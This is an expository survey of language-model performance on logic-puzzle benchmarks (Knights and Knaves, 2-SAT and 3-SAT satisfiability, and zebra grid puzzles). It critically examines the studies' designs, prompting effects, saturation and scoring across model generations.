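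Models being compared should attempt the same puzzles. If one model solves 60 out of 100 puzzles and another solves 70 out of a different 100, the difference is 10 ± 13 points, which could easily be chance. But if both attempt the same 100, and the second solves every puzzle the first does plus ten more, the difference is 10 ± 6 points. Altered copies of a puzzle add less information than new puzzles, because a model that fails one copy will often fail the others. Miller found that accounting for this kind of correlation tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Xie and colleagues made six altered versions of each puzzle, so the same caution applies to their results.

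### What a result has to state

To interpret a score, readers need the report to give the model's version and date, the exact prompt, the number of worked examples in it, the reasoning effort, the token limit, the number of runs, and whether the model could run code. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a reasoning model writes before it answers. Scholz used the medium level for the OpenAI models, which might have scored higher at a higher level.

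The three main Knights and Knaves studies differ on several of these points, so their scores are not directly comparable even for puzzles of the same size.

| | Mondorf and Plank | Xie and colleagues | Scholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a model version | Llama 3 70B Instruct | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | o4-mini-2025-04-16 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0, 4 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Temperature | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
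| Test puzzles per group | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Changing only the prompt can double a model's score. Llama 3 70B solved 29% of Mondorf and Plank's three-character puzzles in set S with no worked examples in the prompt and 60% with eight that included written-out reasoning.

### Progress that came from prompts

Differences in prompting can also look like progress between generations of models. In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) compared three leading models from December 2023 with three from August 2024. They used PrOntoQA, a program that generates true-or-false questions about chains of simple rules, such as whether Max is a reptile given that Max is a cat and every cat is a reptile. They chose its hardest settings, which use rules that are false in the real world and add irrelevant statements. Each model attempted 300 questions under each of six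 prompts.

With no special instructions, GPT-4 from 2023 scored 83% and GPT-4o from 2024 scored 93%. But GPT-4 wrote about two tokens per answer, usually just "True" or "False", and GPT-4o wrote about 300. When the prompt included a worked example and asked for reasoning, GPT-4 scored 94% and GPT-4o 93%. McGinness and Baumgartner conclude that almost all the improvement since GPT-4 came from hidden instructions that companies add to each conversation, or from training models to write out their steps without being asked.

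It is clear from the token counts that the newer models wrote out steps unprompted, but not whether hidden instructions or training caused this. McGinness and Baumgartner describe the gains as "prompt engineering", which fits well only if hidden instructions were the cause, because training, unlike hidden instructions, changes the model itself.

Scores rose again when McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) added three reasoning models from June 2025 in a follow-up, *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* With no special instructions, OpenAI's o3 scored 96.7%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.7% and DeepSeek-R1 94.3%. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 100% under some prompts, though o3 completed only 123 of the 300 questions for one of its perfect scores. The 2023 models had scored much lower without instructions, but GPT-4 had already reached 98.7% in 2023 under its best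 prompt, so the test left almost no room to measure further progress.

Their scoring was also slightly generous. They treated an unclear reply as "False", which is right about half the time, and they reread by hand only the answers that their program had marked wrong. This corrected the cases where the program had misread a right answer, but not those where an unclear reply had been marked right by chance.

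### Models that can run code

The follow-up also tested three small models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. The models translated the questions into a standard form, and Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, did the deduction. In one version, Z3 checked the statement in question and its opposite. If the result was the same for both, the translation had to be wrong, and the model tried again. The small models scored between 98.3% and 100%, at roughly a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's computing cost.

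Giving a model a solver changes the skill being tested, because the model has to translate English into logic correctly and the solver does the reasoning. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) tests this skill with 64 problems, each in an easy and a hard version. The model writes a program in Answer Set Programming, a language in which the programmer describes what a solution must satisfy and a solver finds one.

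In one of the easy problems, a Knights and Knaves puzzle, Alice says that Bob is a knave, Bob says that Alice and Charlie are of the same type, and Charlie says that Alice is a knight. Szeider's program lists the three people, lets each be a knight or a knave, and then rules out impossible combinations. One line forbids Alice and Bob from both being knights, since Alice would then be lying. The program uses eight such lines, two each for Alice's and Charlie's statements and four for Bob's. The solver then finds the only combination left, in which Bob is a knight and the others are knaves, without anyone having to make a supposition.

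Szeider gave the problems to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, which could run its programs, read the solver's error messages and try again. It attempted each easy problem twice and each hard one three times, and solved all 128 problems on every attempt. It ran code an average of two times on the easy Knights and Knaves puzzle and 7.4 times on the hard one.

The perfect score is less independent than it looks, because Sonnet 4.5 was also the main model that Szeider used to draft the problems and their solutions, and Szeider refined the instructions over several rounds by studying failures on a few of the easy problems. But the scoring is sound, because a separate program accepts any proposed solution that meets the conditions, much as satisfiability tests accept any valid witness. An earlier test of the same skill compared the model's program with a reference text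 and rejected three out of four correct programs because they were worded differently.

Most Knights and Knaves tests are trivial for a capable model that can run code, since a short program can try every assignment. High scores with and without code are therefore evidence of different abilities, and readers can't tell which ability was measured if a report omits whether the model had code access.

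### Saturation

A test is saturated when scores are so high that it has little left to measure. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish two kinds of saturation that people often confuse. In ceiling saturation, the two or three strongest models score around 95% or more. In general saturation, most models score above 90%. They argue that only general saturation makes a test obsolete, just as an exam remains useful when only a few students get top marks.

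They illustrate the difference with three models. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%, all within four points of one another. On one of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's own tasks, which scores models by the proofs they write, the same models scored 35%, 94% and 49%, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to the maximum score on that task, but the other two were still far behind it.

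Saturated tests tend to disappear from the reports that AI companies publish with new models. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the 52 tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in such reports. Once a company's models scored highly on a test, the company used it less often in later reports or dropped it. If an old model scores 97% on a test and a new one scores 98%, the result is weak evidence that the new one is better. Deveci and Ataman also suggest that commercial use leads companies to favour tests of coding and tool use. They found that the three companies had adopted no new tests of commonsense reasoning after 2023.

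Deveci and Ataman count a test as saturated once a model from any of the three companies reaches 80%. By this definition, 27 of the 52 tests were saturated. It is looser than either of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's definitions, and it doesn't measure how most models do. Companies can therefore stop reporting a test that still separates weaker models from stronger ones. The published scores then come largely from older models, so readers who rely on them will underestimate current ones.

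By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) was calling the usual design for reasoning tests obsolete. That design uses text-only problems that are easy to grade, that take experts at most several hours, and on which experts still beat AI. Knights and Knaves puzzles follow much the same design, though a generator can always add more characters. Adding characters postpones saturation, but very large puzzles run into length limits again. Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoid problems of that kind because a model may fail by running out of space or making a bookkeeping slip, and either is hard to distinguish from a failure of reasoning.

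## Accuracy on freshly generated Knights and Knaves puzzles

In mid-2024, most open models did little better than guessing on puzzles with three characters. A year later, OpenAI's o4-mini solved at least 60% of every batch it attempted, including batches of puzzles with seventeen characters. Studies over that year used different puzzles and prompts, so their scores aren't exactly comparable, but the improvement is much larger than those differences can explain.

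### Open models in 2024

Mondorf and Plank tested six models that anyone can download: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B.

With no worked examples in the prompt, five of the six models solved between 7% and 21% of the three-character puzzles, depending on the set of statements, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They solved 0% to 5% of the six-character puzzles, compared with 1.6% for guessing. Only Llama 3 70B was clearly above chance throughout. It solved about 30% of the three-character puzzles in each set and 6% to 11% of the six-character ones.

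Mondorf and Plank also tried several other prompts. These are Llama 3 70B's scores on set S, which has accusations, "and" statements and "I am a knight".

| Prompt | 3 characters | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 29% | 22% | 13% | 10% |
| No examples, with a request to think step by step | 23% | 17% | 14% | 12% |
| Eight examples, answers only | 22% | 21% | 16% | 9% |
| Four examples with written reasoning | 46% | 31% | 21% | 16% |
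| Eight examples with written reasoning | 60% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

Only the examples with written reasoning helped much. With them, the model reached its best score, 60% on three-character puzzles, but it solved only 26% of four-character puzzles. If mistakes are independent, a score of 60% corresponds to getting each character right about 84% of the time. At that rate, the model would have solved 51% of the four-character puzzles. With the same prompt, it solved only 33% and 37% of the three-character puzzles in sets I and E, which add "if" and "if and only if". The examples seem to have taught the model a procedure that suited small puzzles of one type.

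### GPT-4-class models and o1

Later in 2024, Xie and colleagues compared 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then among the strongest general models. Each model attempted 100 puzzles of each size from two to eight characters, with no worked examples. The best score apart from o1's fell from 70% with two characters to 11% with eight, while o1 solved 86% with eight and 67% with eighteen.

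Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, a study of training by a different team, list scores at every size for several models.

| Model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% | 73% | 77% | 78% | 75% | 88% | 83% |
| o1 | 83% | 51% | 38% | 38% | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 57% | 49% | 32% | 23% | 21% | 11% |
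| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 42% | 34% | 17% | 9% | 10% | 1% |
| Guessing | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Both papers report the same scores for GPT-4o mini with two, three and eight characters, so the older models' rows probably come from the same test and do not independently confirm its results.

Much of GPT-4o's fall from 68% on two-character puzzles to 11% on eight-character puzzles comes from exact-match scoring, which counts an answer as correct only if it identifies every character correctly. If its mistakes were independent, its accuracy per character would be 82%, 83%, 84%, 80%, 78%, 80% and 76% on puzzles with two through eight characters. GPT-4o scored far above chance at every size.

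In a side experiment that may help explain why these models failed, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini each puzzle 40 times and took its most common answer. This raised its score from 63% to 74% on two-character puzzles, but only from 42% to 43% with three characters and from 1% to 2% with eight.

Voting hardly changed the score on three-character puzzles, so random slips can't explain most of the model's errors there. If the model had a sound method and slipped at random, finding the right answer 42% of the time on every puzzle and spreading its mistakes over the seven wrong answers, the right answer would win almost every vote and the score would rise to nearly 100%. Instead, the model must have repeated the same wrong answers on more than half of the puzzles. It could still have had a roughly sound method with a consistent flaw, such as misreading false "and" statements.

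### Reasoning models in 2025

*Logic-RL* reports that o1 solved 20% of eight-character puzzles, while Xie and colleagues report 86%. Different puzzles can't explain the gap, because *Logic-RL* takes its puzzles from Xie and colleagues' work. The *Logic-RL* scores probably understate o1's ability. Scholz found that o1-mini, a smaller model from the same family, solved between 90% and 98% of puzzles with three to five characters, while *Logic-RL* has o1 at 38% to 51% on those sizes. A short limit on replies or trouble extracting answers could explain the low scores.

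DeepSeek-R1's results in *Logic-RL* are also odd, since it solved 73% of three-character puzzles but 88% of seven-character ones. Harder logic can't explain why it did worse on the smaller puzzles. The o3-mini results have neither problem. Its accuracy falls smoothly from 99% to 83% as the puzzles grow, which implies at least 97% accuracy per character at every size.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 100 kinds of generated task, including Knights and Knaves. On the hard settings, o3-mini averaged 63.5%, DeepSeek-R1 59.5% and xAI's Grok 3 Mini 55.1%. The best models without reasoning training, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 41.5% and 40.3%. The 22-point gap between o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick shows an advantage for reasoning models across a wide range of tasks, but the averages are weak evidence about Knights and Knaves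 because they also cover tasks as different as algebra and visual puzzles written as text.

Stojanovski and colleagues also found that, from easy to hard settings, o3-mini's accuracy fell most on code (72 points), graphs (34), geometry (33) and algorithms (26), so it fell by less than 26 points on logic tasks. They suggest that such drops mean models have "shallow competencies" and may be applying solution templates. A drop alone is weak evidence for this, because a small chance of error at each step would also lower accuracy on problems that need more steps.

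Small models improved quickly as well. In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) tested two newer open models on TruthQuest. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, solved 47.2% of the puzzles. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 solved 63.4%. About a year earlier, Llama 3 70B, which is ten times the size of the DeepSeek model, had averaged about 17% over the same twelve groups with no examples and 24% with eight examples that included reasoning.

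Zhang and colleagues tested whether models do better when told how to reason. They wrote four prompts, each describing a different strategy, such as making a supposition or building a chain of deductions. None made much difference. Phi-4 scored between 45.1% and 49.0%, and the DeepSeek model scored between 61.4% and 63.0%. But at least one of the four prompts led to the right answer on 82.9% of the puzzles for Phi-4 and 90.1% for the DeepSeek model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models would do much better if they could pick the best strategy for each puzzle.

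The figures don't support that very well, because four attempts succeed more often than one even when the strategy makes no difference. If Phi-4's four attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every puzzle, at least one would have been right about 92% of the time. For the DeepSeek model, it would have been about 98%. The actual figures are lower, so chance successes over repeated attempts could account for all of the gain. Comparing them with the results of four attempts under a single prompt would show whether the strategy makes a difference.

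### Puzzles with up to seventeen characters

Scholz tested larger puzzles than any of these studies did, except Xie and colleagues' single result at eighteen characters. Three models first attempted 600 puzzles with three to five characters. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no reasoning training, solved 46% on average, compared with 93% for o1-mini and 97% for o4-mini.

Gemini's best score was 70%, on puzzles with three characters. It solved at most 48% of those with four characters and 43% of those with five. Replacing the job titles with "knight" and "knave" did not help it overall, so it probably had not gained much from seeing puzzles with the usual names in training.

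Scholz then tested only o4-mini, the best of the three, on the puzzles with six to seventeen characters. Its accuracy fell from 99% on the smallest puzzles to as low as 60% with seventeen characters, and it used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew. Apple researchers had reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models wrote less once puzzles passed a certain difficulty. Scholz saw no such drop, but notes that o4-mini was using fewer tokens than some of the models in that paper did when they reached that point.

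Unexpectedly, o4-mini's accuracy never fell below 80% when each statement covered either the fewest or the most people the design allowed. Scholz suggests that short statements are easy to check if the speaker tells the truth, and that long ones make liars easier to catch because a solver can stop at the first false claim.

The longest statements are also easy for a structural reason. If every character says something about everybody else, supposing that one character is truthful determines what everyone else must be. With seventeen characters, a solver needs to test at most 18 of the 131,072 possible assignments, one for each character as the truth-teller and one where everyone is a liar. The number of characters is therefore a poor measure of difficulty by itself, and a batch with seventeen characters can be easier than one with ten.

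### Scores since 2025

There appear to be no published scores by puzzle size for the GPT-5 and GPT-6 models, recent Claude models, or Gemini 3 and 4. Researchers still use the puzzles, but mainly to train small models. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* uses puzzles with two to eight characters, and *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses three to seven. OpenAI's o3-mini already solved 83% to 99% of puzzles in that range in early 2025.

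One reason *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* gives for choosing the puzzles is that they are unlikely to have appeared in a model's original training data. This is true of newly generated puzzles but, as explained earlier, not of the type of puzzle.

In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, on two-character puzzles from Reasoning Gym and tested it on 1,000 more. With ordinary training, a single answer was right 56.8% of the time, and at least one of five answers was right for 90.6% of the puzzles.

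The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a two-character puzzle has only four possible answers, and five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time. If the model had had a 56.8% chance on every puzzle, at least one of five attempts would have been right on more than 98% of them. It must have been getting some puzzles wrong nearly every time, as GPT-4o mini did in 2024.

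Evidence about stronger models has to come from other puzzles. In *The Token Games* (2026), models set puzzles for one another. GPT-5.5 solved 97.6% of those it received, Claude Opus 4.7 92.0% in its better configuration, Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.7%, and GPT-4o 20.8%. The models did not all face the same puzzles, so small differences are not very informative, but the gap between GPT-4o and the 2026 models is too large to be explained this way. Judging from this different test, the 2026 models would probably solve nearly all the eight-character Knights and Knaves puzzles that GPT-4o failed to solve.

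The older curves are most useful for showing how far models could get before reasoning training and how much that training changed. One way to compare the curves is by the puzzle size at which each model's accuracy first falls below 50%.

| Model | First size with a score under 50% |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt, set S | 4 characters (26%) |
| GPT-4o | 4 characters (49%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 characters (48% at best) |
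| o3-mini, high effort | none up to 8 (83%) |
| o4-mini | none up to 17 (60% in its worst batch) |
| o1, in Xie and colleagues' test | none reported, with 67% at 18 |

The three models without reasoning training all fall below 50% accuracy at four characters, even though the tests differed. Nobody seems to have found the puzzle size at which reasoning models fall below 50%. If o1 kept the accuracy per character implied by its score at eighteen characters, about 98%, it would do so at around 32 characters. Newer models would presumably stay above 50% on larger puzzles than that.

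Some failures at these sizes may have little to do with logic. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning model that attempted a puzzle about twelve people. It began with a valid method and reached two scenarios, one with five truth-tellers and one with four. It then looked for a way to choose between them, wrote that it was "at a loss", and kept repeating the same sentence. A scoring program would mark this wrong, just as it would a false deduction.

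### How people solve these puzzles

In "The Psychology of Knights and Knaves" (1989), Lance Rips proposed that people solve Knights and Knaves puzzles by making an assumption, applying a small set of mental rules, such as inferring "X" from "X and Y", and dropping the assumption if they reach a contradiction. He used this theory to count the steps each puzzle should need, and found that people did worse on puzzles with more steps.

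Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne argued instead, in "Meta-logical Problems: Knights, Knaves, and Rips" (1990), that people imagine the situations that the statements allow, which they called mental models, rather than apply formal rules. On this view, a puzzle is hard when the solver has to keep several possible situations in mind. They also argued that people pick up strategies suited to particular puzzles. For example, two islanders who make the same claim must be of the same type, so anyone who says the two are of different types is a knave.

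They also devised puzzles about deduction itself. Mondorf and Plank quote one in which logicians always make valid deductions and politicians never do. A says that either B is telling the truth or B is a politician, but not both. B calls A a liar. C deduces from these claims that B is a politician. The solver has to work out whether C is a logician.

The arithmetic used earlier solves this puzzle. Let a and b stand for whether A and B are telling the truth, and p for whether B is a politician. A's statement gives a = b + p, and B's gives b = a + 1. Substituting the second into the first gives a = a + 1 + p, so p is 1. B is therefore a politician, C's deduction was valid, and C is a logician. The solver never finds out which of A and B is telling the truth. Puzzles like this would test whether a model can judge somebody else's reasoning, which ordinary Knights and Knaves puzzles don't require.

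Rips's disagreement with Johnson-Laird and Byrne also applies to models. Longer chains of deductions should cause more errors if models struggle to apply rules, while the number of open possibilities should matter more if they struggle to keep track of those possibilities. Scholz's puzzles vary both statement length and the number of characters, so they could help distinguish these explanations. But the thesis reports only accuracy and average reasoning tokens for each size and statement length, not how many steps or possibilities each puzzle involved.

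Human and model scores are not directly comparable. Mondorf and Plank, Xie and colleagues, and Scholz did not give their puzzles to people, so there are no human scores on the same items. People in psychology experiments usually see the puzzles for the first time and have to keep most of their reasoning in their heads, and they sometimes get tired or give up. Models have read published puzzles with their solutions and can write thousands of words before answering.

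Average scores for people and models also mean different things. A group of people might average 50% because half of them solve nearly every puzzle and the other half solve almost none, whereas a model's 50% depends on which puzzles that one system can solve and how consistently it solves them. A comparison can show at most that larger puzzles and longer deductions are harder for both.

### What a correct answer leaves open

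Luck can't explain the high scores of reasoning models, and neither can recall of stored answers when the puzzles are newly generated. But Scholz points out that a good answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their own scores. OpenAI hides the reasoning of o1-mini and o4-mini, so Scholz could not check how these models reached their answers or rule out that they used other means, such as tools.

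When every character talks about all the others, a solver can test one supposition at a time without nesting another inside it, so o4-mini's scores of 80% or more on those batches are compatible with a fairly simple method. Puzzles whose statements each cover only two people are a stricter test. Supposing that one speaker is truthful settles just two others, and each liar's statement leaves three possibilities open, so a solver will often have to make a second supposition before settling the first. On these puzzles, o4-mini still scored 80% or more with up to seventeen characters.

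## Tests on satisfiability and grid puzzles

Scholz's seventeen-character batches showed that the number of characters in a Knights and Knaves puzzle is a poor guide to its difficulty. Satisfiability problems give test designers finer control over difficulty. A designer can write two formulas of the same length, with a contradiction that takes four steps to find in one and forty in the other.

A "satisfiable" answer is also easy to check, because the model can give a witness, an assignment that makes the formula true. Any valid witness will do, so designers can keep formulas with several solutions. An "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to support, because the solver has to show that every assignment fails, and nobody knows how to keep such proofs short for formulas in general. Developers also use solvers to train models, as in *SAT-RL* (2026).

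### Contradictions in 2-SAT

In a 2-SAT problem, every clause joins at most two parts with "or". Unlike 3-SAT, 2-SAT has a known fast general method, which also shows where a contradiction lies. The method rewrites each clause as two "if" statements, so "A or B" becomes "if A is false, then B is true" and "if B is false, then A is true". These statements, drawn as arrows, form the formula's implication graph.

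Suppose a party has four rules:

- Dora stays away or Emil comes.
- Emil stays away or Dora stays away.
- Dora comes or Fay comes.
- Fay stays away or Dora comes.

If Dora comes, Emil comes by the first rule, so Dora stays away by the second. If she stays away, Fay comes by the third rule, so Dora comes by the fourth. The arrows form a loop from "Dora comes" to "Dora stays away" and back, so no guest list satisfies all four rules. A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its graph has a loop that contains both a statement and its opposite. Removing the fourth rule breaks the loop, and Dora can stay away while Fay comes.

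Solving 2-SAT requires the same kind of supposition as Knights and Knaves puzzles, but in a simpler form. Each consequence follows from a single earlier one, and a supposition that leads to no contradiction is always safe to keep, so a solver never has to nest one supposition inside another. Failures on 2-SAT are therefore evidence of trouble with following long chains of consequences rather than with nested search.

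Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, built a test from five families of 2-SAT formulas.

| Family | Construction | Satisfiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction cycles | a loop like Dora's, of any length | no |
| Tied variables | a few free variables, with every other variable equal to one of them or to its opposite | yes |
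| Forced values | pairs such as "x or a" and "x or not-a", which together force x, plus some easy clauses | yes |
| Bridge | one group of variables with only "p or q" clauses, another with only "not-r or not-s" clauses, and one clause linking the groups | yes |
| Copies | a formula followed by a copy of itself with new names | same as the original |

For each family and size, they generated ten formulas and used a program to word each one in six ways, for example as rules about party guests, lit rooms or locked doors, so each score is based on 60 prompts. They tested seven open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. The table shows how often five of the models correctly identified contradiction cycles as unsatisfiable.

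| Model | 5 clauses | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 96.7% | 81.7% | 76.7% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 98.3% | 88.3% | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.7% | 93.3% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 83.3% | 41.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 18.3% | 11.7% | 20.0% |

Ten formulas are a small sample. The margin of error on GPT-OSS-120B's 40% is about 12 points if its results on the six wordings of a formula are independent, and about 30 points if they are always the same. Its decline is larger than either margin, and none of its replies hit the length limit. The limit probably explains part of the Phi results, because Es-sebbani and colleagues counted replies that hit it as wrong. Across the whole test, these made up 15% of Phi-4-reasoning's replies and 31% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's.

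### Why a yes or no is not enough

Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in the test without reasoning training, got every five-clause contradiction cycle wrong because it nearly always answers "satisfiable". It gave that answer on 88.3% of all the contradiction cycles, though none of them has a solution.

The reasoning models made the same mistake less often. GPT-OSS-120B called 26.4% of the cycles satisfiable, which accounts for all of its errors on them. Nearly all the errors of Qwen3-Next-80B, OLMo-3 32B and QwQ 32B were also of this kind. The models probably fail to find the contradiction in a long chain and conclude that none exists. Testing their own proposed assignments would have exposed the mistake, since no assignment satisfies these formulas.

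A bias towards "satisfiable" raises scores on the families that do have solutions. On tied-variable formulas with ten clauses, Llama 3.3 70B always answered "satisfiable", correctly, but only 1.7% of the assignments it gave as witnesses were valid. That is no better than choosing assignments at random, which would succeed one time in 32, or about 3%, because the ten clauses tie five variables to others.

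Stronger models show the same gap on larger formulas. With 50 clauses in the tied-variable family, GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered "satisfiable" every time but gave a valid witness in only 8.3% of cases. The invalid witnesses don't prove that it guessed, because one mistake among dozens of variables invalidates a witness. Still, its perfect yes/no score is very weak evidence that it can solve these formulas.

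A solver can satisfy a bridge formula by making every variable in one group true and every variable in the other false, except for the one variable that the linking clause mentions. GPT-OSS-120B found a satisfying assignment for every bridge formula with 20 clauses, but for only 53.3% of those with 100 clauses and 23.3% of those with 200.

Es-sebbani and colleagues also tested changes that do not affect the logic. Changing the order of the clauses affected scores on every family they tried it on, and a random order raised scores on tied variables. Fifty clauses followed by a renamed copy of themselves were about as hard as a hundred different clauses, and the models' written reasoning rarely used the repetition. When a language model rewrote each clause as a few sentences of a detective, spy or heist story, scores fell by about 25 points. Much of that loss probably comes from misreading,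 since the solver must first extract each clause from the story.

At 75 clauses, evenly split loops were harder than loops with one long side and one short side, which the researchers had expected to be hardest. This may be because both halves of the proof are long when the loop is evenly split. The effect did not hold across other sizes.

### The hardest 3-SAT formulas

For 3-SAT, where each clause has three parts, the ratio of clauses to variables largely determines how hard a random formula is. A clause such as "a or not-b or c" rules out one of the eight combinations of values for its three variables, so a random formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. Formulas are easier when they have few clauses per variable, because almost any attempt leads to a solution, or very many, because contradictions turn up quickly.

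The hard formulas lie in between. For large formulas, the chance of being satisfiable falls abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 at a ratio of about 4.267 clauses per variable. Researchers call this drop the phase transition. (The average number of solutions stays above 1 until a ratio of about 5.2, because a few formulas with many solutions pull the average up.) SAT solvers take longest near the phase transition, because solutions are rare there and a solver may discover a wrong choice only after many further steps.

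Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tested five models on about 5,000 random formulas on both sides of the transition. In one version, each variable is a dish and each clause is a diner, who is satisfied if the order includes at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one they dislike. The model has to list the dishes to order, or give an empty list if no order satisfies everyone. Another version presents the formula as lists of numbers.

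GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well on the easy formulas, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the transition. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in the main comparison with reasoning training, did better on the hard formulas than the others did on the easy ones. The other models were more accurate on formulas with more solutions, as one would expect if they were partly guessing, while R1's accuracy barely depended on the number of solutions.

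High scores on the easy formulas are weak evidence of reasoning. At the largest size in the test, ten variables and 110 clauses, fewer than one random formula in 2,000 has a solution. A model that answers "unsatisfiable" whenever the list of clauses is long will almost always be right. Hazra and colleagues suggest that models do use such cues.

They interpret the fall near the transition as a sign that models fail once such shortcuts stop working. That is reasonable for the four models without reasoning training, though occasional mistakes could also cause a fall where searches are longer. The contrast with R1 on the same formulas is stronger evidence. In a case they examined closely, R1 tried values, followed the consequences and backtracked when it reached a contradiction, while GPT-4o never backtracked. R1 still made mistakes, such as considering only 47 of 48 clauses or giving up before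 it had tried every branch.

Ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments, and at that size the transition is gradual, so the test is weak evidence about larger formulas. R1 was also nearly perfect on the random 2-SAT problems in this study. Later results on contradiction cycles from Es-sebbani and colleagues show how much such performance depends on the kind of formula, though they did not test R1.

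### Satisfiability problems told as stories

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned 2,100 formulas into short stories. In one of them, Alice, Bob and Carol are musicians who may each play jazz, rock, both or neither. The story sets four conditions: Carol plays rock; either Carol doesn't play rock or Bob plays jazz; either Bob doesn't play jazz or Alice plays jazz; and Alice doesn't play jazz. The first three force Alice to play jazz, so the four can't all hold.

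GPT-4o wrote the stories, with one condition for each clause. To catch mistranslations, a model turned each story back into a formula, and a solver checked that this formula had the same answer as the original. Each puzzle has between 4 and 50 conditions, and Wei and colleagues call it hard if it has more than 30. This measures a puzzle's length more than how hard it is to search for a solution, since a contradiction can involve only a few of the conditions.

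OpenAI's o4-mini had the best overall score, 89.4%. On the hard puzzles, it was right about 91.1% of the satisfiable ones and 65.0% of the unsatisfiable ones. A model that usually guesses "satisfiable" will score far below 50% on unsatisfiable puzzles, so 50% is the wrong baseline for the second figure, although Wei and colleagues describe that figure as close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, for example, was right about 81.1% of the satisfiable hard puzzles and 18.9% of the unsatisfiable ones. It answered "satisfiable" about 81% of the time in both cases, so its answers gave no information about whether a puzzle was satisfiable.

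Not every model leans that way. DeepSeek-R1 did better on hard unsatisfiable puzzles (83.6%) than on hard satisfiable ones (71.4%).

Wei and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each explanation supported the answer. For satisfiable puzzles, this meant checking whether the explanation gave a valid assignment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right about 83.0% of these puzzles but gave a valid assignment for only 46.1%. For o4-mini, the figures were 95.0% and 73.2%. The assignment scores probably understate the models a little, because the judge sometimes overlooked part of an assignment and rejected a sound answer. In a hand check of 100 examples, its verdict was right in 93%. A program like the one in the 2-SAT study would not make that mistake, but the model would have to write its assignment in a fixed format.

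### Grid puzzles

In a grid puzzle, the solver fills in a table from clues. Zebra puzzles are grid puzzles about a row of houses, each with its own owner, pet, drink and so on. A clue might be "the cat lives next door to the doctor". In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated zebra puzzles in many sizes.

A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has a search space of (N!)ᴹ arrangements, because the values of each attribute can be assigned to the houses in N! ways. Three houses with two attributes give 36 arrangements, and five houses with five attributes give about 25 billion. The main finding of *ZebraLogic* is that models' accuracy falls as puzzles grow, which it calls the "curse of complexity".

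The size of the search space is only a rough measure of a puzzle's difficulty, because some clues rule out more arrangements than others. In a five-house puzzle, "The doctor lives in the first house" rules out four fifths of the arrangements at once, while "the doctor does not live next to the cat" rules out far fewer and may be useless until the solver knows more. A large puzzle with many direct clues can therefore be easier than a small one with only indirect clues.

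Puzzles made for people give another measure of difficulty. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 kinds of puzzle from Simon Tatham's collection, each at four levels. GPT-5, a 2025 model, solved 83.8% of the trivial puzzles, 69.5% of those rated easy for people, 58.1% of the normal ones and 5.7% of the hard ones. The three open models, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, solved at most 1% of the hard puzzles. GPT-5 wrote four times as much on normal puzzles as on trivial ones, but only 15% more on hard puzzles than on normal ones.

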